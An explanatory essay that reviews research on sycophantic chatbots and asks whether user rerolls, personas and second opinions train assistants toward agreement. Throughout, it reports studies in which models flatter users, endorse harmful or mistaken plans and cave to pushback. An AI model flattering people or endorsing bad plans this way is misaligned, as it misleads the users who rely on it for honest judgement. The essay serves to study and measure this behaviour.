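People can also disagree with themselves. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to act on that desire. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The baker may want reassurance tonight and still want to be someone who listens to bad news about her business. Some ChatGPT users describe a similar conflict. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a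 study of Reddit discussions, about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction in connection with sycophancy, and one user described coming to accept the flattery out of loneliness before trying to stop.

On Frankfurt's view, a persona chosen after some thought may reflect what someone really wants better than a reroll made in irritation. If the baker picks "Candid" on Monday and retries a candid answer on Friday, it isn't obvious that the company should treat Friday's click as the truer preference. But she could equally choose a gentle persona deliberately, for instance if she knows that harsh criticism makes her give up. A persona can also outlast the reasons for choosing it, particularly when it applies to every chat.

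### Whether a persona can change only the manner

The autonomy argument is easiest to accept if personas change only the wording of an assistant's answers, not their substance. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with no persona, an "objective" persona, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. All four versions scored 53–54% on a hard general-knowledge test, so the personas hadn't noticeably reduced the model's knowledge. But when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 82% with the objective persona, 60% with no persona, 45% with the mildly sycophantic persona and 9% with the strongly sycophantic one.

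That test measures resistance to argument, and a reroll involves no argument. The gap between the personas was much smaller when the user only suggested a wrong answer in the question. The objective persona wrongly changed its answer 3% of the time, and the strongly sycophantic persona about 10%. The strongly sycophantic persona was instructed to put agreement above accuracy, so its failures don't show that an ordinary friendly persona would behave the same way.

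One comparison suggests that developers can partly separate a persona's manner from its substance. In answers about personal and social matters, the mild and strong flatterers each validated the user in 94% of responses, but the strong one accepted the user's assumptions in 72% and the mild one in 59%. When the researchers presented the same quarrel from each side, the strong flatterer absolved both parties 63% of the time and the mild one 41%. A warm persona that holds firm on the facts therefore seems achievable, although none of the four personas fit that description.

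It isn't clear whether people would like such a persona. Participants in the same study each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On average, they rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strong flatterer 4.47. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the persona expressed it, because the persona instructions changed both. If people mostly disliked the expression, better personas could make honest answers more popular.

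A persona that changes only an assistant's tone can still affect what people believe, so a company can't assume it is harmless. In the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and a friendly closing line. Among people who saw a wrong answer, warmth roughly doubled the odds of accepting it. It had no significant effect on how often they found the correct answer, so the evidence of harm is mixed.

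Flattery may do less damage than its critics fear if people know to discount it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. They recorded which way each person leaned before some of them consulted a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but didn't leave people significantly further apart than those who had no chatbot. People were also somewhat less willing to use the more sycophantic version again.

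The researchers' explanation is that people roughly know how much an assistant flatters and adjust for it, but are misled when it flatters more than they expect. This favours accurately labelled personas. Someone who picks a persona called "Cheerleader" can discount its praise, which she couldn't do if she thought she had only picked a warmer tone.

Personalisation can also give a model more clues about what a user hopes to hear. In its follow-up account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. People have a good claim to choose their assistant's tone, but a company that offers personas should test how each one affects the answers.

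### Second opinions and optional stopping

People who distrust flattery often advise comparing several models. One Reddit user recommended always checking at least three independent sources. *LLMartini* (2025) reports that users tend to consult several models to get more comprehensive results, and that 63% thought three to five were enough to compare. If one model endorses a bad plan and two others don't, a user who compares them sees disagreement that she would have missed by asking only the first.

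But the result depends heavily on when she stops. Suppose that each of three models endorses 20% of bad plans, that their errors are independent, and that the baker's plan is bad. If she asks all three and goes with the majority, she gets the wrong answer about 10% of the time, half as often as if she had asked one. If she stops at the first model that approves, she gets the wrong answer 49% of the time, more than twice as often as if she had asked one. Real models share training data and methods, so their errors probably overlap. If all three always made the same mistakes, both figures would be 20%.

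Statisticians call the second habit *optional stopping*. *Big little lies* describes it as testing the data repeatedly as they come in and stopping once the result is statistically significant. Significance usually means a *p*-value below 0.05, where the *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. A researcher with unlimited time and money would be certain to get a *p*-value below 0.05 eventually, even if there were no real effect. In one survey, 15.6% of researchers admitted to optional stopping.

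A few extra looks at the data can make a false positive likely. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* gives the example of a researcher who gets a *p*-value of 0.08 when there is no real effect. If she then adds up to four batches of data, each a quarter the size of the original sample, and recalculates after every batch, she has a two in three chance of reaching 0.05 at some point.

Seeking more evidence isn't always this harmful. *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* shows that if researchers collect more data only when the first result is very close to the threshold, false positives rise modestly, up to a limit. By analogy, the baker does little harm by asking again after hearing "it could go either way", but asking again after a clear, well-explained "no" is riskier.

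The danger also shrinks if she counts the answers she discarded, as the earlier calculation showed. Similarly, some statistical measures are unaffected by optional stopping because they use all the evidence collected, regardless of why the researcher stopped.

Some evidence suggests that people search in a one-sided way. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* cites the finding that patients seek a second medical opinion less often after good news than after bad. The paper notes, however, that a dire diagnosis is usually rare, so a patient may doubt it because it is improbable rather than because it is unpleasant.

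Laboratory tasks can separate some of these causes. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people who had made a choice about what they saw then gathered more information from the option they had chosen. This bias was stronger when they were more confident, and it disappeared when the experimenter controlled which evidence they saw. For chat apps, this suggests that showing a fixed set of answers together may be safer than letting the user request them one at a time. In *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, people who sought out positively biased information also formed rosier beliefs and held them more confidently.

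*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested a fixed set of AI advisers. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one on income (74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but there was no significant difference on reoffending. With five advisers, they were not significantly more accurate than with one on any task.

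When one of the three AI advisers agreed with a participant and the other two didn't, the participant was more likely to keep their first answer than when all three disagreed, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the income task, when all three AIs disagreed with a participant's correct first answer, the participant kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one AI agreed. When the participant was wrong and all three AIs were right, 90% of participants switched to the correct answer, but only 46% did if one AI made the same mistake. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. For a baker with a bad plan, one approving model among three could therefore be enough to keep her from changing her mind, even if she reads all the answers.

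Lu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in two further experiments, in which participants always saw a second opinion. They followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right. In the experiment with 516 participants, it made little difference whether they believed the opinion came from a person or from another AI. Letting people request the opinion looked more promising. Those who asked at least once followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people without that option, and they didn't reject good advice significantly more often. But this result comes from 31 matched pairs, and it appeared only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

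In the trivia experiment, people who consulted another AI were more accurate overall, but when the original chatbot was wrong, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. Asking more models is therefore a reasonable habit, though the clearest benefit was confirming correct answers. It helps least when someone who particularly needs to be challenged stops at the first model that agrees with her or uses that agreement to ignore the others.

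### Users who work against flattery

Some people use the same controls to get more criticism. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* looked for such users on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. The researchers searched it for 73 sycophancy-related terms and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written by 54,014 users between July and December 2025. They identified recurring themes by reading the material, then used word lists to estimate how common each was.

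The users had worked out several tests for flattery. One proposed business ideas with obvious flaws and found that ChatGPT supported them anyway. Others pretended to be a different person, asked the same question with a different slant, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. Some said these models had criticised work that ChatGPT praised.

About 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. The user with the flawed business ideas set up a persona that would challenge faulty reasoning and gently correct factual errors, and reported that it worked. Another supplied notes from counselling sessions and asked the model to imitate the therapist. Some asked the model what they were overlooking or what prejudices they had. Others reworded their questions, for example by asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of saying they suspected an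 allergy.

Some went further and switched models. One user moved to Grok partly because it had responded to an offensive joke with "that's rude", which the user found refreshing. Others skimmed past the compliments or stopped using AI for emotional matters altogether.

These accounts show that some users don't want flattery, but not how many. People who post about sycophancy on Reddit are probably more bothered by it than most, and the forum's users tend to be younger, Western and technically minded. The search terms included general words such as "conversation" and "letter", so the percentages are rough. By the same method, positive feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour appeared in about 10% of the discussion and negative ones in about 9%. Many of the people who valued it were dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health.

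Naveed and Fain's experiment makes it plausible that prompts like those in the forum posts can work, although the posts themselves can't establish that they did. The researchers gave a model an objective persona, with instructions to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. On a set of two-option questions where the user stated a view, the model with this persona agreed with the user 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a neutral model, compared with 72% without a persona. Participants gave this persona lower ratings, but the researchers assigned personas at random, so those ratings may not apply to people who choose one like it.

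Even a fairly small group of such users could weaken the effect of rerolls on training. In the earlier hypothetical, users rerolled half of challenges and a tenth of agreements, so agreement won mixed pairs 5 to 1. Suppose one user in ten instead rerolls half of agreements and a tenth of challenges. Overall, users then reroll 46% of challenges and 14% of agreements, and the ratio falls to about 3.3 to 1. Training at strength 1 would raise agreement from 20% to 45%, instead of 56%.

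That offset may not appear, because people who write a good anti-flattery prompt have less reason to reroll. When a blunt answer satisfies them, they create no preference pair, and if the company's logs omit their instructions, nobody can tell that they asked for bluntness. The people who most want disagreement could therefore have little influence on the default model that everyone else uses.

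## Whether people select away from answers that challenge them

The erosion argument depends on people rerolling more often after an answer that challenges them than after one that agrees with them. The earlier worked example used a hypothetical ratio of 5 to 1. Experiments support the direction of this difference fairly well, at least for personal advice. Its size is much less certain, because the experiments mostly measure which answers people like rather than which ones they discard.

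### How often models side with the user

People can only reject challenges they receive, so how often models challenge them matters. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models' responses to 3,027 requests for personal advice with answers from Reddit users or advice columnists. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. For the advice requests and the statements about potentially harmful actions, an AI grader judged whether each response explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

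The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. In the October 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues list an endorsement rate of 39% for humans on the advice requests and rates from 77% to 94% for the models, with an average of 87%. That is a gap of 48 points, and it makes the models more than twice as likely as humans to endorse the user. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time, against 0% for the community's verdicts. They endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which rounds to 49. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead took the figure to mean that a model is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user.

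These rates leave out every answer that took no explicit position, which was most of them. GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in 39% of all its answers to the advice requests, compared with 12% for the human advisers. By this stricter measure, two of the smaller models endorsed users less often than humans did. GPT-5 explicitly declined to endorse the user in 4% of its answers, compared with 19% for humans. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may be different for the models people use now. Still, someone who asked a model for personal advice in 2025 probably met open disagreement only occasionally.

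### What affirmation does to the people who receive it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum and read one reply, which either took their side or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, each participant described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

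The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the sycophantic replies than after the critical ones, on scales of about seven points.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
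| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smaller but still present when people discussed their own lives. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the effects came from what the replies said.

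The last row bears most directly on the premise, and the effect it reports is smaller than it looks. In the live chat, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their likelihood of returning to it 13%, or 0.61 points, higher than people who spent eight rounds hearing that they were in the wrong. The second group's average rating must therefore have been about 4.7 out of 7, which is above the midpoint. The published confidence interval implies an effect of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the flattered group would report a stronger intention to return than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

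The critical chatbot was also an odd stand-in for warranted disagreement. It was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. This was defensible for the imagined conflicts, because the community had already judged the poster to be in the wrong. But for the live chats, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Someone told that this was morally unacceptable has a decent reason to distrust the chatbot.

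The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show whether people liked praise, disliked blame, or both.

### Attraction to praise or aversion to challenge

If people enjoy praise but don't mind being challenged, they might drift towards a flattering persona or model after trying several, because they can compare them. But a challenging answer would give them no more reason to reroll than a neutral one would.

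The choice experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did include a neutral chatbot, and its results fit this explanation better than the idea that challenge repels people. The sycophantic chatbot got 273 of the 500 votes. The reported test statistic implies that the other two got 125 and 102, though not which got more, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The challenging chatbot therefore did about as well as the neutral one, when it should have finished well behind if people found challenge unpleasant in itself. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were also more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice.

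People chose the sycophantic chatbot over the challenging one by 2.2 to 1 or 2.7 to 1, depending on which total belongs to the challenging one. Both ratios are well below the 5 to 1 in the earlier worked example. In the same calculation at strength 1, they would raise agreement from 20% to between 35% and 40%, rather than to 56%. That is still a large increase, but it assumes that people reroll in the same proportions as they choose between chatbots, which may not be true.

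The same researchers also followed people for three weeks. They assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot and asked them to hold 12 conversations about plans that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. Yet the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three groups, and 84% of participants finished all 12 sessions. They may have stayed largely because they earned a $10 bonus for finishing and couldn't switch chatbots. The study at least shows that people will keep talking to a challenging assistant when they have a modest reason to.

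An experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published online by *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, found a similar split between what people like and what makes them think. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the research, reports that 438 people each picked a relationship problem that was troubling them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

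The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement. If that is typical, many people have little experience of an assistant that challenges them, and their first reaction to one may differ from how they would feel after a month.

The longer messages are a clue that some people respond to a challenge by explaining themselves and continuing the conversation instead of rerolling the answer.

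Lee gives no effect sizes for the experiment and notes that it covered only one conversation about one kind of problem. It also measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. People may react differently to a correction about money or medicine. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, for instance, participants made decisions about investing and giving, and were slightly less willing to return to a more sycophantic chatbot. Still, personal advice is a common use of AI. In a South Korean government survey that Lee cites, 44% of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 18% said they had followed its advice on a major decision such as leaving a job or a partner.

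### Why an unwelcome answer gets a second look

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied a similar behaviour called *selective exposure*, the tendency to choose information that supports what one already thinks. The meta-analysis *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) found a moderate preference for supportive information, of 0.36 standard deviations, or odds of about 1.9 to 1 by a standard conversion. However, people tended to prefer unwelcome information when it would help them achieve a goal.

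Whether the baker avoids the arithmetic may therefore depend on what she wants from the conversation. She needs it if she is still deciding on a price, but it would mostly embarrass her if she has already announced the price cut to her staff.

*Motivated scepticism*, the tendency to examine unwelcome conclusions more critically than welcome ones, fits rerolling better than selective exposure does. Selective exposure concerns what people choose to look at, and someone who rerolls has already seen the unwelcome answer. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave people a supposed medical test. Those who got an unfavourable result took longer to accept that the test was finished, rated it as less accurate, and were more likely to test themselves again, much as a user might reroll an unwelcome answer.

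People can select away from answers that challenge them without feeling that they are dodging the truth. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which people discussed political issues, such as gun control, with a chatbot. Participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. The third experiment, with 1,183 participants, separated chatbots that supplied facts from chatbots that merely validated or disagreed, and it was the validation that people enjoyed. Cheng and colleagues also found that participants described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If the baker thinks the first answer was biased, she will feel that she is being diligent when she asks again.

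People who seek another answer after one that challenges them are sometimes being diligent. *Patterns in the Use of ChatGPT for Information Validation* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a conference talk by Evelyn Jonas about how people use AI to deal with information that challenges their opinions. Such information can cause discomfort, but it can also lead people to search more actively. They might reroll, ask a second model or spend an hour going through the accounts, and only some of these are ways of avoiding the answer.

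Other findings suggest that people tolerate more challenge than these theories imply. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) reports that chatbots that gave balanced accounts of the news tended to earn the trust even of people with strong conspiracy beliefs. However, a balanced answer is milder than a contradiction, because it presents other opinions while letting readers keep their own. The baker, by contrast, can't reasonably keep believing that her profit will rise at her expected sales once she has seen the arithmetic.

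People also often defer to AI. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which participants who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell to roughly 31% when the chatbot was wrong, compared with about 46% for people working without one. Users this trusting might well accept a challenge without objecting. But a tentative answer to a test question is easier to drop than a plan for one's own business, so the finding probably overstates how readily the baker would give in.

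### What chat logs show about rejected answers

Records of real conversations should be better evidence than any of this. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections, LMSYS-chat-1M from Chatbot Arena and WildChat from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. They looked for user messages expressing dissatisfaction with the previous response and sorted them into four kinds: rephrasing the request, saying the response was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something missing.

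Such complaints were common in long conversations, where more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Refusals explained few of them. Models refused in about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, and refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. This suggests that users were complaining about ordinary failures, such as an incomplete answer or a misread request. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the automated method for finding feedback made enough errors that it could hide a moderate difference in refusal rates. On conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

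Rephrasing a request is probably the closest of the four kinds to a reroll, since the user asks for much the same thing again. But Liu and colleagues did not record whether the rejected response had contradicted the user. If the baker wrote "No, that's wrong", she would count as dissatisfied whether the assistant had misread her costs or got them right.

Companion apps generate huge numbers of swipes, but most of them probably have little to do with disagreement. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,468 user-written character descriptions from Character.AI and 2,078 Reddit posts about the app. It found that people mainly wanted romantic role-play and stories set in imaginary worlds. Some users complained that the chatbots made scenes too sexual or violent, and others that they didn't go far enough. A user who swipes away a dull line of dialogue is editing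 a story that contains no mistaken claim for the model to endorse or correct.

None of these studies counts rerolls, so it is unknown how many follow disagreement rather than an error, a refusal or an answer of the wrong length or tone. The share could be small even if people do select away from answers that challenge them. Suppose that 4% of answers challenge the user, which is the rate of explicit criticism from GPT-5 in the advice test, and that people reroll 25% of those answers and 5% of all others. They would be five times as likely to reroll a challenge, but only about one reroll in six would follow one. A company that looked at its logs as a whole would mostly see rerolls made for other reasons, and could miss a strong bias against disagreement.

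### From a rating to a reroll

A lower rating is weak evidence that someone would discard an answer. People retry when an answer falls below a personal threshold, and the average rating can drop without many answers falling below that threshold. The average can also drop because a few people strongly dislike criticism while everyone else barely minds it. It would then describe neither group well, and most of the logged retries would come from those few people.

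Laboratory participants also differ from ordinary users. They are paid, have only one chatbot, and often discuss a conflict that ended long ago. A user in the middle of a quarrel with her sister has more at stake and can retry the answer. The experiments could therefore understate people's aversion to challenge as easily as overstate it. Unlike opinions given to researchers, discarded answers show what people did when they had a choice, and companies can log and train on them.

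Companies could use their logs to test whether users reroll challenging answers more often than agreeing ones. Responses are sampled randomly, so if a model endorses a particular mistaken claim about half the time, chance decides whether the user who made it sees an endorsement or a challenge. With suitable privacy protections, a company could collect such messages and generate fifty new responses to each to estimate *p*, the probability that the model endorses the claim. It could then compare the reroll rates of users whose messages had a similar *p* but who saw different answers. It would have to adjust for length and tone, since challenges may tend to be longer or colder. A randomized experiment could show users agreeing or challenging answers of the same length and warmth, but it would require deliberately telling some of them that a bad plan is good.

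The comparison should include both users who were right and users who were wrong. If people reroll mistaken challenges much more often than accurate ones, they are mainly catching errors, and their rerolls could improve a model. If they reroll both equally often, the accuracy of the challenge isn't affecting their decision to reroll.

People could still be rerolling because the answer surprised them, as in Cheng and Reshidi's model, rather than because it hurt their pride. Pleasant surprises would help to tell the two apart. Suppose the baker's loaves cost £1.50 each to make and she fears that the price cut will lose her money. An assistant that says her profit will rise contradicts her with good news. If people reroll answers like that as often as bad news, surprise is the likelier cause, but if they accept them, they are probably rerolling to escape bad news.

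It would also help to ask a random sample of users who reroll whether the first answer was wrong, too long, unfriendly or just worth checking, although few will admit that they wanted a more agreeable one. The researchers should count how often users argue, edit their message, switch models or leave, because someone who closes the app after a challenge has rejected it without rerolling.

If users reroll 5% of agreeing answers and 10% of challenging ones, the study would need about 430 messages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rates are 5% and 6%, it would need about 8,000 in each group, but the smaller difference would also matter much less. At strength 1, that ratio of 1.2 to 1 would raise agreement from 20% to only 23%.

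## Whether a new sample, persona or model gives a more agreeable answer

Retrying can get the baker agreement only if the answer changes. On most questions it probably won't, because models tend to reach the same verdict each time they receive the same prompt. Most of the variation comes from a minority of borderline questions. Changing the assistant's instructions or moving to another model can change the answers much more, though it can also make them less agreeable.

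### Rerolling an easy question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could answer easy questions correctly every time. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of the groups.

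Rerolling explains little of that drop, because a perfect group requires 16 correct answers to four different questions. When a single question was repeated unchanged, the same five models answered correctly all four times in 94–98% of cases. GPT-6.2 Astra gave both right and wrong answers to the same question only about 0.4% of the time, and when it failed a question, it nearly always failed every time.

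Smaller models were much less consistent. Four tries at the same question produced a mixture of right and wrong answers about 25% of the time with GPT-6 Luna and 31% with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Some large models also became less reliable at lower reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 Astra's share of questions answered correctly on all four tries fell by nearly 20 percentage points at low effort. Rerolls may therefore change more answers for people on free plans or fast settings.

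None of this measures disagreement with a user. Some questions contain a false premise, but the user never says they believe it or hope it is true. A model that counts mugs perfectly could still waver when the baker says she is excited about her price cut.

### Rerolling a moral verdict

Moral questions are a closer test, because the person asking usually has a stake in the answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. GPT-4.1 reached the same verdict in three separate runs on 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%. These are older models, and the researchers used a fairly low temperature, which makes answers more consistent.

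Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, so a user who rewrites her message is more likely to get a new verdict than one who presses retry. However, the new verdict may be less favorable to her. When the researchers added a line in which the narrator defended their own conduct, the models often blamed the narrator more.

Other repeated tests also found fairly stable verdicts. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that models asked identical yes-or-no questions days or weeks apart gave the same answer between 85.6% and 98.8% of the time. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations rated responsibility in healthcare cases ten times each. Their most common rating came up in a median of 63–84% of tries, depending on the question. Ratings naturally vary more than yes-or-no answers because a one-step move on the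 scale counts as a change even if the overall judgment is the same.

Averages like these could come from every question varying a little or from a few varying a lot. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) sampled 21 verdicts from each model on each of 240 short moral stories. All 21 verdicts agreed on 175 to 223 of the stories, depending on the model. They split on the other 17 to 65, where a reroll had an obvious chance of changing the verdict.

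Even 21 identical verdicts don't prove that a model will never give a different one. They are compatible with a 13% chance of the opposite verdict on each try, which would give a user about a 75% chance of getting it at least once in ten tries. A company that wants to know whether a determined user can get a bad plan endorsed would need to sample more than a couple of dozen replies.

The stories didn't say which verdict the user wanted. In a second step, Huang and Zhang had the user reply with the opposite opinion from the model's. This shifted the verdict about 40 points more on stories where the model's own draws had clearly split than on stories where they had all agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict more often with the opinion than without it, by 92 points on its ten clearly split stories and 18 points on the unanimous ones. The reply didn't shift Claude Opus 5's verdicts on either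 kind of story.

That experiment tests arguing rather than rerolling, but it suggests a limit on what rerolls can add. A user's opinion has the most influence on the same questions where a new sample might give a different answer. If the baker's first message says what answer she hopes for, a model whose answers vary between samples may agree immediately, and she would have no reason to reroll.

Huang and Zhang also found that a fresh sample changes a verdict more easily than a second request in the same conversation. They took stories on which a model had given both verdicts, put the less common one into the conversation, and asked again without pressure. The model returned to its usual verdict only about half as often as independent samples would have, and about 40% as often if the earlier verdict came with a written rationale. A model seems more likely to repeat an answer that is still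 in the conversation. A reroll removes that answer, so the baker's correct first answer can't influence the second.

### Rerolling a whole conversation

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy itself across repeats. In this benchmark, an AI plays a user who sends five messages and adapts to the replies. For example, a user worried about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulating test data. Another AI judges whether the assistant endorsed more than the evidence supported. The judge's ratings agree with those of human raters about as well as the human raters agree with each other.

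The researchers ran 100 sycophancy scenarios three times with each of three models. Only 49–62% of scenarios got the same pass or fail verdict all three times. When two runs of the same scenario were compared, one passed and the other failed in 29% of pairs. The models failed about 55% of these conversations, so repeating an honest conversation produced a sycophantic one roughly a third of the time.

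That is a lot of variation, but even more pairs, about half, would have differed if every scenario had carried the average 55% risk. Some scenarios evidently produced sycophancy nearly every time and others rarely did. With a uniform *p* of 55%, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, gives an 80% chance of at least one sycophantic conversation in two tries. The observed figures imply about 70%.

A real reroll would probably vary less than these repeats, because the simulated user's messages also changed. An AI auditor attributed 69% of the differences between repeats to the simulated user and 21% to the assistant. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar test, in which 148 persuasion conversations were each run twice with identical settings and reached the same verdict 79.1% of the time. The simulated user's messages could also change between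 those runs.

The repeats changed in both directions, so the overall failure rates stayed within 3–5 points from one run to the next.

With ordinary instructions, the models failed in 47% of conversations, but only 6% of the failures that the researchers could locate were in the first reply. The clearest failure therefore came in the first reply in about 3% of conversations. The true share of first replies with a failure may be higher, because the judge quoted the clearest failure, not necessarily the earliest. Still, a user who rerolled the first answer in a conversation like these would usually get another honest one, and would be more likely to get agreement if she kept pressing.

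### What a model knows about the user

Memory features add facts about the user to the context, much as a persona adds instructions, so experiments on memory give some idea of how much added text can change an answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. They wrote each message for one of 953 invented users. The messages cover facts, morals, the user's view of themselves, the user's work and the nature of AI, and use tactics such as flattery, hostility and emotional pressure.

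Many measures of sycophancy count any agreement, but the SycoDrift grader also considers whether the user's claim is valid. It sorts each reply into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags *inappropriate agreement* when the reply fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader matched human experts' judgements on 92.9% of 99 held-out examples.

The researchers then gave 14 models the same messages but varied the text before them. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user who wrote the message directly before it raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference.

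Conversation history had a smaller effect. About 32,000 tokens of conversation with an invented user raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even if the conversation belonged to someone else. The same length of unrelated maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points, so long context alone doesn't explain the increase. The personal content seems to matter, perhaps because it makes the exchange feel more like a chat between acquaintances than a request for a judgement.

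The profile had less influence when it was further from the message. With the maths and science text between them, inappropriate agreement was only 2.42 points above the level with no added text. The user's attitude made a larger difference than any of these changes. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

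These results don't show what happens when someone selects a persona such as "Friendly", because the profiles describe the user rather than the assistant. The results also come from invented users and messages designed to cause trouble, so they are better evidence of what can change a model's answers than of how often those changes happen in real chats.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students sent their ordinary questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, averaging 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

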